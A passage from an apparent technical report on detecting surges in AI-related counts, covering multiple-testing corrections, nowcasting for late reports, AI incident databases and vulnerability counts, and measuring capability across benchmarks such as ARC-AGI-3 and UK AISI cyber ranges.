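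| Method | False alarm within 14 days | Detected, rise of 0.5 standard deviations | Detected, rise of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated threshold, 10% limit | 11% | 35% | 51% |
| 5% test every day | 31% | 55% | 68% |
| Bonferroni, 10% limit | 6% | 27% | 44% |

The Šidák correction, an exact version of Bonferroni for independent tests, gave the same results as Bonferroni here. The simulated threshold kept the false alarm rate close to the 10% target and detected more changes than either correction. The unadjusted test detected even more changes but produced false alarms at three times the permitted rate.

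Martin and colleagues also applied the method to 40 adolescents and young adults, with a limit of 20% over seven days. It found 86 changes in 34 of them, but nobody had recorded when their behaviour really changed, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

The limit applies to each person separately. If all 40 had been stable, it would have allowed false alarms for about eight of them each week. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 200 independent series to 20% a week, an operator would have to limit each series to 0.11%. With 1,000 simulations, that threshold would depend on a single extreme result. Simulating all 200 series together and recording the lowest p-value among them would be better, and would also account for correlation between series. The method assumes a stable baseline, so the operator of a fast-growing service would first have to remove the trend from its data.

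### Limiting the false share

Two false alarms matter less among fifty real alerts than on their own. The false discovery rate therefore measures the expected share of reported surges that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the usual way to control this rate, ranks the series by strength of evidence and lowers the threshold for reporting a surge as more series show strong evidence.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas apply this idea to the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. Suppose an operator monitors 200 series and wants the expected share of false alarms in any report it makes within a year to be at most 10%. If one series surges alone, its statistic must reach 200 × 365/0.10, or 730,000. If ten surge together, each statistic must reach only a tenth of that. When evidence accumulates at 0.5 nats a day, a lone surge takes about 27 days to detect and ten simultaneous surges take about 22, compared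 with 12 days for a detector with an average run length of one year.

In their simulations of 100 series, this procedure raised a false alarm in 3% of the runs without a change, the same as Bonferroni, but it flagged real changes sooner. When ten series changed, it took 85 observations to flag 80% of them, compared with 104 for Bonferroni. When fifty changed, it took 77, compared with 112 for Bonferroni.

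Controlling the false share separately each day is not enough. In another of their experiments, a standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at the 5% level raised a false alarm within 400 observations in 91% of runs without a change. If nothing has changed, the first alert is always false, which makes the false share 100%. Any detector with a finite average run length eventually raises such an alert. Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore let the permitted false share grow with the expected monitoring time. In the example with 200 series, the limit is 10% for one year and 20% for two.

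*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes a simpler option for an operator that can estimate how often surges occur. The operator calculates the probability that each series has already surged, and raises an alert when this passes a threshold common to all series. A threshold of 90% keeps the expected share of false alerts at or below 10%, provided the estimate is right. With two surges a year among 200 series, each series surges once a century on average. Reaching 90% then takes about 12.7 nats of evidence, or 25 days at the same rate. If each series surged once a year, it would take 16 days.

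### Grouping related series

Grouping reduces the number of detectors and combines evidence of a shared surge. Suppose the operator sums its 200 series into 20 groups of ten. Each group's detector then needs an average run length of only 608 days to keep false alarms to one a month in total. As in the CUSUM example, each series averages 100 events a day with a variance of 400, and a surge raises the average to 120. The table assumes that the series are independent and that each detector is designed for the rise it has to detect.

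| Series surging in the group | Evidence in the group total | Delay with grouping | Delay for one series monitored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 nats a day | 128 days | 17 days |
| 3 | 0.45 nats a day | 14 days | 17 days |
| 10 | 5 nats a day | 1–2 days | 17 days |

Grouping by region would help detect a surge that affects every customer in a region but would hide one caused by a single customer. Correlation between the series also reduces the benefit of grouping. If each pair of the ten series has a correlation of 0.3, the detection delay when all ten surge rises to about five days.

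Some detectors combine evidence across series in more elaborate ways than adding the counts. Halme and Koivunen compared six of them on 100 simulated series, keeping the total evidence constant. Methods that give little weight to weak evidence from individual series were fastest when only one series changed. A method that shrinks its estimates of the individual changes became more competitive as more series changed. An operator that expects both surges in a single series and surges across many could run one detector of each type, each at half the false-alarm rate. By the logarithmic rule, each detector would then need ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, more evidence before raising an alarm, which adds about 1.4 days of delay at 0.5 nats a day.

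A group alert does not identify the series responsible, so staff have to search the group. Dandapanthula and Ramdas found that combined detectors usually raised an alarm sooner than detectors that had to identify the changed series, but the search may take up some of the time saved.

### Requiring a second signal

An operator can also wait for a second measure, such as spending, to confirm a rise in requests. Suppose spending looks high by chance 5% of the time, independently of requests. The 12 false alarms a year then fall to 0.6. If spending is high in 80% of the real surges that the first detector catches, the operator detects 72% of real surges, or 1.44 a year, down from 90%. The share of alerts that are real rises from 13% to 71%.

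If a second measure must confirm a rise, the operator has to wait for the slower of the two. When spending figures arrive weekly, for example, confirmation can delay an alarm by up to a week, even if the rise is already obvious in the other measure. The benefit also depends on the two measures having different sources of error. Token counts would be a poor check on request counts, because a flood of automated traffic raises both.

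England's surveillance staff gave alarms a higher score when several systems raised them at once. Lake and colleagues found that this score predicted the final decision better than whether the alarm was a repeat or went against the national trend, and nearly as well as the size of the rise. But staff used the score in making those decisions, so the finding isn't independent evidence that alarms raised by several systems were more often important.

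## Correcting recent counts for late reports

The detectors described so far treat the latest count as final. That is reasonable for requests, which an operator's servers log at once, but many other events take days or weeks to appear in the data. A cardholder may not notice until the end of the month that a fraudster used their card to pay for an AI subscription, and a moderator may confirm an abusive request days after a user sent it. Until the late reports arrive, the newest counts are too low. According to *Value of evidence from syndromic surveillance with cumulative evidence*, they may stay below an alert threshold until most of the reports are in, which delays detection or prevents it.

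### The reporting triangle

Analysts organise late reports in a reporting triangle, with a row for each day of events and a column for each reporting delay. The table shows a hypothetical operator's counts of confirmed abusive requests as of a Friday evening. Usually 40% of reports arrive on the day of the event, 30% a day later, 20% after two days and 10% after three.

| Day of event | Same day | 1 day later | 2 days later | 3 days later | Total so far | Share usually in by now | Estimated final total |
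|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 38 | 31 | 21 | 9 | 99 | 100% | 99 |
| Tuesday | 42 | 29 | 19 | 11 | 101 | 100% | 101 |
| Wednesday | 40 | 32 | 18 | | 90 | 90% | 100 |
| Thursday | 44 | 33 | | | 77 | 70% | 110 |
| Friday | 48 | | | | 48 | 40% | 120 |

The empty cells, which form the triangle, stand for events that have happened but that nobody has reported yet. Abuse has probably risen since Tuesday, but the totals so far show it halving because they leave out these events. The same-day column is a fairer comparison because all its figures had the same time to arrive, and it rises from 38 to 48.

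Statisticians call this problem right truncation. The data leave out every event whose reporting delay is longer than the time since it happened. In Germany's 2011 salmonella outbreak, the national Robert Koch Institute knew by week 45 that 34 people had fallen ill in week 43. The final number was 63, according to Salmon.

To fill in the triangle, an analyst has to know when each report arrived, and many databases don't keep that date. Germany's published COVID-19 file, which De Nicola, Schneble and colleagues (2020) used in *Regional now- and forecasting for data reported with delay*, gave the date on which a local office had registered each case, but not the date on which the case had entered the national file. The team therefore downloaded the file every day and compared the copies. On 25 September 2020 it listed three infections among Munich women aged 60 to 79 with a registration date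 of 22 September, and a day later it listed six. An operator or outside observer who keeps only the latest version of a data set can't reconstruct this history.

### Dividing by the share already reported

The simplest correction is to divide the count so far by the share of reports that have usually arrived by this point. For Friday, that share is 0.40, so the 48 reports received give an estimate of 48/0.40, or 120 events.

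Under Poisson noise, a count of 48 has a standard deviation of √48, or 6.9. Dividing both by 0.40 gives an estimate of 120 with a standard error of about 17, so a 95% range for the underlying daily rate runs from 86 to 154, which easily includes an unchanged rate of 100. By Saturday, when about 70% of Friday's reports are in, the standard error falls to 13. With complete data it would be 11, so most of the improvement comes on the first day of waiting.

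The error is smaller when the goal is only to estimate how many events happened on Friday, perhaps to plan the moderators' workload. A formula from *Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks From Laboratory Data With Reporting Delays* (Noufaily, Farrington and colleagues, 2016) treats the day's total as fixed and gives a standard error of about 13 on Friday evening. Surge detection should use the larger standard error, because it also includes the ordinary variation in the number of events per day.

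The correction assumes that reports keep arriving at their usual speed. Suppose the moderators get a better tool and the same-day share rises from 40% to 50% without the analyst noticing. A normal day of 100 events then produces 50 same-day reports, and the analyst estimates 50/0.40, or 125 events, which looks like a surge. If the remaining reports arrive in their usual proportions, the estimate falls to 107 after one day, 102 after two and 100 after three. Seeing this decline in the estimates for several days in a row is a sign that reporting has sped up.

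### Regression and Bayesian versions

Insurers have long had the same problem with late claims. Their chain-ladder method estimates how much a row typically grows from one column to the next. In the table, the rows from Monday to Thursday together had 164 same-day reports and 289 after one more day, a factor of 1.76. The next two factors are 1.27 and 1.11. Multiplying all three gives 2.49, and 48 × 2.49 is again about 120. The method uses Wednesday's and Thursday's rows even though they are incomplete.

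Bastos, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *A modelling approach for correcting reporting delays in disease surveillance data*, describe the regression that underlies the chain ladder. Its usual form is

log λ(t,d) = μ + α(t) + β(d),

where λ(t,d) is the expected number of events from day t with a reporting delay of d days. The term α(t) sets the level of each row, and β(d) sets the share in each column. An analyst can add weekday effects for both the event and the report, or let regions share information.

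In the basic regression, Friday's level depends only on Friday's 48 reports. Bastos and colleagues instead assume that each period's level is probably close to the previous period's, and let β vary gradually in the same way. Their Bayesian model uses a negative binomial distribution and simulates many possible completions of the triangle, so it produces a range of totals. They built it for weekly data such as dengue cases in Rio de Janeiro, where fewer than half of the reports arrived within a week and no more than 90% within nine weeks.

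Reporting delays can change over time. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (Lison, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) allows for this by modelling the chance that a waiting report arrives on a given day, and letting that chance vary from week to week and between weekdays. New York City's health department used a simpler method for mpox, according to *Nowcasting to Monitor Real-Time Mpox Trends During the 2022 Outbreak*. It used only a two-week moving window of diagnoses, and it stopped displaying estimates for weekends because its software couldn't adjust for weekdays.

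Using data from earlier days makes a nowcast steadier but can hide the start of a surge. Suppose Friday's level is estimated at 100 from previous days, with a standard error of 10, and at 120 from Friday's own reports, with a standard error of 17. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared standard error gives about 105, which removes three quarters of the apparent rise. Noufaily and colleagues make the same point about outbreaks and therefore use smoothing sparingly.

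### When growth distorts the delay

A surge also makes reporting look faster than it is. Suppose events grow by 35% a day and reach 100 today. With the usual delays, 40 of today's events are reported today. Yesterday had 74 events, of which 30%, or 22, are reported today. The two days before that add 11 and 4. Same-day reports therefore make up 40 of today's 77 reports, or 52%, although still only 40% of events are reported on the day they happen.

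An analyst who uses the 52% without correcting it estimates Friday's total as 48/0.52, or about 92, instead of 120. The bias is worst during fast growth, when an operator most needs the nowcast. During a decline the bias reverses, because few of the reports are of recent events and so delays look too long.

*Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) recommends grouping events by the day they happened and following each group forward. Recent groups also need a correction for right truncation. The correction divides the probability of each delay by the probability of any delay short enough to have been observed. In the table, 44 of Thursday's 77 reports, or 57%, came on the same day. By Friday evening only delays of zero or one day could have appeared, so the expected same-day share is 0.40/0.70,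 also 57%, and Thursday's reports are consistent with the usual delays.

Even the method that Charniga and colleagues recommend estimated delays poorly in simulated epidemics with very rapid growth and long delays. They also advise against correcting for both truncation and growth, because doing both overcompensates and makes the estimated average delay too long. An operator whose reports all arrive within a few days can avoid most of these problems by estimating delays from only the rows whose reports have all arrived, but it will react later when reporting speeds change.

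### Mpox in England, 2022

During England's 2022 mpox outbreak, the UK Health Security Agency needed weekly estimates from data with long and changing delays. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (Overton, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) describes the models it used. The agency had recorded 3,484 cases by 31 August. The team left out people who had recently travelled abroad, since many may have caught the disease there, and counted the rest by two dates: when symptoms began and when a clinician took the specimen. Symptoms begin closer to the time of infection, but their dates took longer to be reported. The symptom counts were about as complete after eight days as the specimen counts were after three.

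All the models were negative binomial regressions with a smooth epidemic curve and weekday effects, but they treated the delay differently. One version fitted a flexible curve to the delay within the regression. The other first fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard formula for waiting times, to individual patients' delays and corrected the fit for right truncation. The team compared the nowcasts for each of the latest nine days with the eventual counts.

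| Counted by | Delay model | 95% intervals containing the final count | Bias | Interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specimen date | Flexible curve | 94% | 0.10 | 5.97 |
| Specimen date | Weibull | 94% | −0.06 | 3.67 |
| Symptom date | Flexible curve | 94% | 0.19 | 2.03 |
| Symptom date | Weibull | 94% | 0.04 | 2.02 |

A positive bias means a model tended to estimate too many cases. The interval score penalises both wide intervals and intervals that miss the true count. For specimen dates, the Weibull version had a score nearly 40% lower with the same coverage. The flexible version also occasionally produced estimates more than 100 times the true count. The team removed these before scoring, so the table shows it performing better than it did.

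Reporting procedures changed twice midway through the outbreak. From 30 June, tests took an extra day to process. A week later, laboratories stopped processing on Sundays, which delayed specimens from Fridays and Saturdays by about another day. A model fitted to the old delays would have shown a false fall in cases because of the missing reports. Overton and colleagues learned of the changes from the staff who handled the data, and rewrote the older records as if the new procedures had always applied. This raised the coverage for specimen dates from 91% to 94%, though the interval score improved only from 3.77 to 3.67.

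A similar fix for symptom dates had mixed results. Staff often added the symptom date about two days after they first reported the case, so the team lengthened the recorded delays by two days. This reduced the bias from 0.14 to 0.04 but worsened the interval score from 1.41 to 2.02. The team preferred the version with less bias.

The nowcasts by symptom date failed for about a month because many symptom dates were never reported. Local health teams at first filled in a detailed questionnaire for every patient, but the questionnaires became optional as cases rose. The share of cases with a symptom date fell from over 90% before June to about 50% from mid-July. The model first overestimated the counts and then underestimated them. Overton and colleagues therefore excluded June from the scores for symptom dates, so the 94% coverage applies only to the later, more stable period. A nowcast can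 correct for late reports, but it can't distinguish a fall in events from a fall in the share of events that are ever recorded.

Despite these problems, nowcasting by specimen date could show the course of the outbreak sooner than counting new reports. Counts by specimen date peaked at the end of June, one to two weeks before counts by report date. In May, cases grew by about 35% a day, the rate in the example above, which was fast enough to affect estimates of delays. However, Overton and colleagues think that rising awareness brought in a burst of reports and exaggerated this growth rate.

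An operator should check that a nowcast beats a simpler baseline. A later study of norovirus in England, *An application of nowcasting methods*, adapted the mpox model and compared it with the count for the same day a week earlier. That baseline needs no estimate of the reporting delay, but it can't show a surge until a week after the surge starts.

### Running a detector on incomplete counts

A nowcast varies more than a complete count, so it needs a higher alert threshold. For a service that averages 100 events a day with Poisson noise, a threshold of 130 on complete counts would produce a false alarm about once every two years. A nowcast from same-day reports has a standard deviation of 16 on ordinary days instead of 10, so it would exceed 130 about once every five weeks.

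Salmon solves this by adjusting the threshold instead of the count. If 100 reports are expected in total and 40% arrive the same day, the expected count that evening is 40, with a standard deviation of 6.3, and a limit three standard deviations higher is 59. All the uncertainty is then in the threshold, and staff who investigate an alert are looking at reported cases rather than estimated ones.

The next table gives such thresholds for the hypothetical service as a day's reports come in, and the chance that a single day with 150 expected events exceeds them. The last two columns use the negative binomial model from the earlier examples, with a variance of 400 at a mean of 100. Both cases assume the analyst knows the delays exactly.

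| Wait after the event day | Share reported | Threshold, Poisson | Chance of an alert | Threshold, variance 400 | Chance of an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 59 | 55% | 68 | 26% |
| 1 day | 70% | 95 | 83% | 114 | 33% |
| 2 days | 90% | 118 | 92% | 145 | 35% |
| 3 days | 100% | 130 | 95% | 160 | 36% |

With Poisson noise, waiting one day is worthwhile unless the operator has to act within hours, and waiting longer adds little. In the noisier series, the operator would miss most single-day increases of this size even with complete data. Most of the uncertainty comes from real variation between days, which waiting for late reports doesn't reduce, so the operator gains more by combining evidence from several days than by waiting for any one day's data to be complete.

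Testing each day again as its reports arrive creates a multiple-testing problem. If reports can be up to three days late, the detector tests each day four times, which can make a false alarm for that day up to four times as likely. Noufaily and colleagues avoid this by testing only once a week. They add up the reports received so far for the current week and the previous few weeks, and compare the sum with the number expected by that point. They calculated how well this test performs when a disease's weekly cases suddenly double from ten to twenty, with 15% of reports arriving in the same week and 50% in the next.

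| Earlier weeks included | Chance of detection | Average delay when detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 0 weeks |
| 1 | 71% | 0.9 weeks |
| 2 | 96% | 1.4 weeks |
| 3 | 99.8% | 1.7 weeks |

The detection figures somewhat favour the longer windows, because each row counts detections up to the week when the outbreak fills the window, which gives the test one attempt in the first row and four in the last. Still, a detection rate of 22% is too low to rely on, and Noufaily and colleagues settled on two earlier weeks for delays of this length.

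In another simulation, reporting delays changed gradually. When the chance of a waiting report arriving rose by 15% a year, false alarms increased from 0.5% to 1.8% of weeks for a disease with 100 cases a week. The change had no clear effect for diseases with ten or fewer cases a week, because random variation was much larger than the error in the delays. AI services often have far higher counts, so they are more exposed to this error.

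An operator can avoid nowcasting by counting events on the day their reports arrive. Those counts never need revising, but they make a sudden surge look gradual. If events jump from 100 a day to 150, the hypothetical operator receives 120 reports on the first day, 135 on the second, 145 on the third and 150 on the fourth. Reports can also arrive in batches. When Noufaily and colleagues applied England's existing detector to a year of data by report date, it raised an alert for a norovirus peak that appeared only because laboratories had sent many results at once. It also missed a rise in the gut infection *Campylobacter jejuni*. The same detector flagged 14 weeks of that rise when run later on complete data by specimen date, and the new test flagged six of the 52 weeks as the data came in.

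Detectors that accumulate evidence, such as CUSUM, must account for the uncertainty in several incomplete days at once. Lison and colleagues draw 50 possible completions of the recent data and run the next step of their analysis on each. An operator could do the same with a CUSUM and raise an alert only if it crosses its threshold in at least, say, 45 of the 50 series. Lison and colleagues warn that a separate smoothing step between completing the data and analyzing it can bias the result when delays are long. They prefer a single model that estimates the delays, the counts and the growth together.

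### AI incident databases

Public records of harm from AI have the same weaknesses as outbreak data, but there is less information for correcting them. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which gathers news reports and merges those about the same event. US airlines are legally required to report accidents, but there is no such general requirement for AI, so the database describes its contents as public incidents, not all known ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that no AI incident reporting scheme yet operated on a wide scale.

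The newest annual totals are provisional. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that incidents from past years are still being added to the database. Suppose 80% of a year's incidents are in the database by the following January. If the true number rises from 100 to 120, an analyst who compares the new year's 96 entries with the previous year's complete total will see a 4% fall.

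Nowcasting would correct recent counts if the reporting delays were known, but there appears to be no published measurement of the time from an AI incident to its entry in a public database. An outsider could start measuring by saving a dated copy of a database every week, as De Nicola and colleagues did daily with the data they studied. The delay from the event itself would be harder to measure. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes unavoidable uncertainty about the cause, severity and extent of incidents, and the starting date of a harm that builds up gradually may be just as unclear.

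Even a perfect correction for late reports would leave the counts incomplete. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer attention from journalists. The problem is similar to the missing symptom dates in the mpox data, but here the share of events that get recorded is probably rising, which exaggerates growth.

### Legal reporting deadlines

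New laws should produce more regular data. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both periods begin when the developer learns of the incident, so neither law limits how long discovery can take. In the health emergencies that Bochner and colleagues reconstructed, discovery typically took much longer than notifying the authorities.

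A reporting deadline doesn't show how quickly reports arrive. Brazilian rules require doctors to report dengue within seven days of identifying a case, yet most of Rio's reports took longer. A regulator will therefore have to measure the delays by recording when each incident happened, when the developer discovered it and when the report arrived.

The new deadline could also create a false surge. Suppose developers discover one incident a day and have always reported each one exactly 15 days later, then switch to three days for incidents discovered from 1 January. Between 4 and 15 January, two reports arrive each day, one for an incident discovered in December and one for an incident discovered in January. January's total is 43 reports instead of 31. Counting incidents by date of discovery removes the false surge. An analyst who combines the two states' figures would also have to remove duplicates,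 since a developer may have to report the same incident to both.

### The 2026 surge in recorded software flaws

The number of newly recorded software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit, has become an indirect sign of what AI systems can do. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reported more than 100,000 for the year by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. At that rate, the full-year total would be at least about 2.3 times that of 2025.

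These figures count publications, which can come long after discovery. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maintainers privately and agrees to an embargo, a period of silence while they write a fix. If discoveries doubled overnight and every flaw had a 90-day embargo, the public count would not rise for three months. Publication also comes in batches. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). It may have discovered some of them in earlier months.

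Backlogs add a further delay, and their length depends on the surge. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of security flaws that its AI has found. A VulnCheck review counted 217 flaws that the ledger marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% had a recorded fix. If maintainers published flaws only after fixing them, nearly all of these flaws would be missing from public counts.

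A backlog can make a large, short surge in discoveries look small and long. Suppose maintainers can fix and publish 100 flaws a week, and discoveries rise from 80 a week to 200. The public count rises by only a quarter, to 100, while the queue grows by 100 a week. If discoveries return to 80 after ten weeks, the queue holds 1,000 flaws and takes almost another year to clear. The public count stays at 100 a week until then. A nowcast based on delays from before the queue formed would miss most of the surge.

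Clubic also reports that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. If so, the number of exploited flaws has more than doubled along with the total. The share for recent months may still rise, since attackers have had less time to exploit the newest flaws and researchers have had less time to notice when they do. Counting flaws on the day a finder reports them to maintainers would give the earliest warning of a surge in discovery. Anthropic's ledger makes this possible for one finder, but there is no comparable count for other finders.

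## Measuring capability repeatedly and on one scale

Testing models directly reveals their capabilities sooner than counting published software flaws does, but a single test usually gives poor warning of a surge. While the test is too hard, every model scores near zero, so improvements don't show. Scores then climb over a few model releases, and once they approach 100%, the test can't measure further gains. Statisticians call these limits floor and ceiling effects.

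### ARC-AGI-3

AI systems' scores on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 rose from the bottom of the scale to the top in eight months. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released the test in March 2026. It is a set of short computer games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. People can solve all of the games.

The table shows scores on 55 games that ARC Prize keeps private. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. The scores for May and September come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For November, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the adapted score, and Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes the standard one.

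| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The scoring rule pushes low scores even closer to zero. For each level of a game, the number of actions a good human player needed is divided by the number the model needed, and the result is squared. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that completes only the first level scores 6.7% if it is as efficient as the human, and 0.7% if it needs three times as many actions. A model could therefore go from solving nothing to solving the first level of every game this inefficiently, and its total would rise by less than a percentage point.

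Counting completed levels would have shown such progress earlier, but less reliably. For its May analysis, ARC Prize studied 160 replays and reasoning records from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while misunderstanding what a click did. The second level required the correct rule, and the model never recovered. ARC Prize concluded that completing early levels is a noisy signal of understanding.

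Small scores are noisy too. One fully solved game out of 55 adds 1.8 points, so the rise from 0.5% to 1.5% could have come from a single game. A score of 7.8% is equivalent to more than four solved games, which is harder to attribute to chance. When GPT-5.6 Sol reached that score in July, Alberto extended the trend in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and expected models to saturate the test by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the adapted setup about two months later, so the test gave a short but usable warning.

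A change in the test setup can look like a surge in capability. In the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to keeping that reasoning and summarising old context instead of cutting it off. Effort settings also affect scores. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. An analyst who compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is therefore mixing a better model with a better setup, when the like-for-like rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

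A jump on one test may also reflect training for that kind of test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 beat its predecessor by a much smaller margin and roughly tied with two other models. The smaller gain is a good reason not to infer a general surge from one test, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic trained for ARC-AGI-3.

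### A network that models either never or always broke into

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got a more abrupt result in December 2026. Its Zero Energy test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The model has to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems, and the designers planted no route for it to find. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and that models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

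The success counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

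AISI tested the models with their safeguards off and no defenders watching the network. An error in the range's router also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. The error made the range easier than AISI intended, but it probably doesn't explain the difference between the models, since it was part of the range.

The result was late as well as sudden. GPT-6 Astra had been available to paying users since September, but AISI did not publish its findings until 1 December. If a test takes five months to build, the capability it was meant to detect can easily appear before the test is ready.

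Partial progress gives earlier warning when a test has many steps. AISI's older range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Suppose each step has the same chance of success and a run ends at the first failure.

| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
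|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

The average number of steps more than doubles between the first two rows, while the chance of finishing remains close to zero. Real steps differ in difficulty, though, and one very hard step can stop every model at the same point. AISI uses The Last Ones to track how models progress through the attack. Zero Energy has no planted route and therefore no set list of steps, so AISI would have to define milestones that any attack must pass, such as obtaining the first password.

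By May, models had already begun to finish The Last Ones. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. These results were a warning that models might soon complete harder ranges, but they couldn't show how soon.

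Tests by the security company Irregular support a similar conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol already had some successes on Irregular's hardest test, FrontierCyber, which asks models to compromise current, widely used software. But *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model had crossed no new threshold, because GPT-5.5 had identified the same most severe flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported a sharp increase with the next model. Easier tasks showed little of this increase because the older model was already close to the maximum score. Average success in simulated network attacks, for example, rose only from 94% to 100%.

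Measuring cost gave no earlier warning either. GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost per success on Irregular's challenges was similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly higher. On Zero Energy, cost per success could not be calculated until a model succeeded. Cost is more useful once models succeed every time, because it can still show improvement when the success rate can no longer rise. Both Astra models succeeded every time, but the newer one's median cost was 61% lower.

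### Item response theory

An analyst can avoid the limits of a single test by combining easy and hard ones. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. For AI, models replace the students, and tasks or whole tests replace the questions. The two-parameter version predicts a model's score as

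score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability. The test's two parameters are its difficulty, D, and its slope, α. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A test with a steep slope goes from floor to ceiling over a narrow range of capability.

In a hypothetical example, all slopes are 1 and test X has difficulty 0. Model P scores 73% on X. The formula gives that score when capability exceeds difficulty by 1, so P's capability is 1. P scores 27% on test Y, so Y's difficulty is 2. Model Q scores 73% on Y, which makes its capability 3, and 12% on test Z, which makes Z's difficulty 5. Model R takes only Z and scores 50%, so its capability is 5. P and R have never taken the same test, but the analyst can place them four units apart.

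The next table shows the predicted scores of these models and a later one, S.

| Model | Capability | Test X | Test Y | Test Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 73% | 27% | 2% |
| Q | 3 | 95% | 73% | 12% |
| R | 5 | 99% | 95% | 50% |
| S | 7 | 99.9% | 99% | 88% |

Capability rises by two units each time, but someone who saw only test Z would think progress had suddenly accelerated between Q and R, and someone who saw only test X would think it had nearly stopped.

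The theory also shows that a test measures capability less precisely when a model fails or passes nearly every task. If a model attempts n tasks of equal difficulty and passes a share p of them, the standard error of its estimated capability is 1/(α√(np(1 − p))). For 50 tasks with a slope α of 1, the standard error is 0.28 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 at 90% and 1.0 at 98%.

Zero Energy is an extreme case. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%. If GPT-5.6 Sol had failed twelve out of twelve runs, its true rate could have been as high as 22%. With a slope of 1, those two rates are 2.5 units apart, which is roughly the smallest jump that fits the results. The results don't rule out a larger jump of any size.

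### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI produces the best-known index of this kind, and Anthropic has since made its own version. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe Epoch's method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of all possible combinations, and left out models with results on three tests or fewer. They then used a least-squares fit to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best predict all the scores together. The fit does not use release dates.

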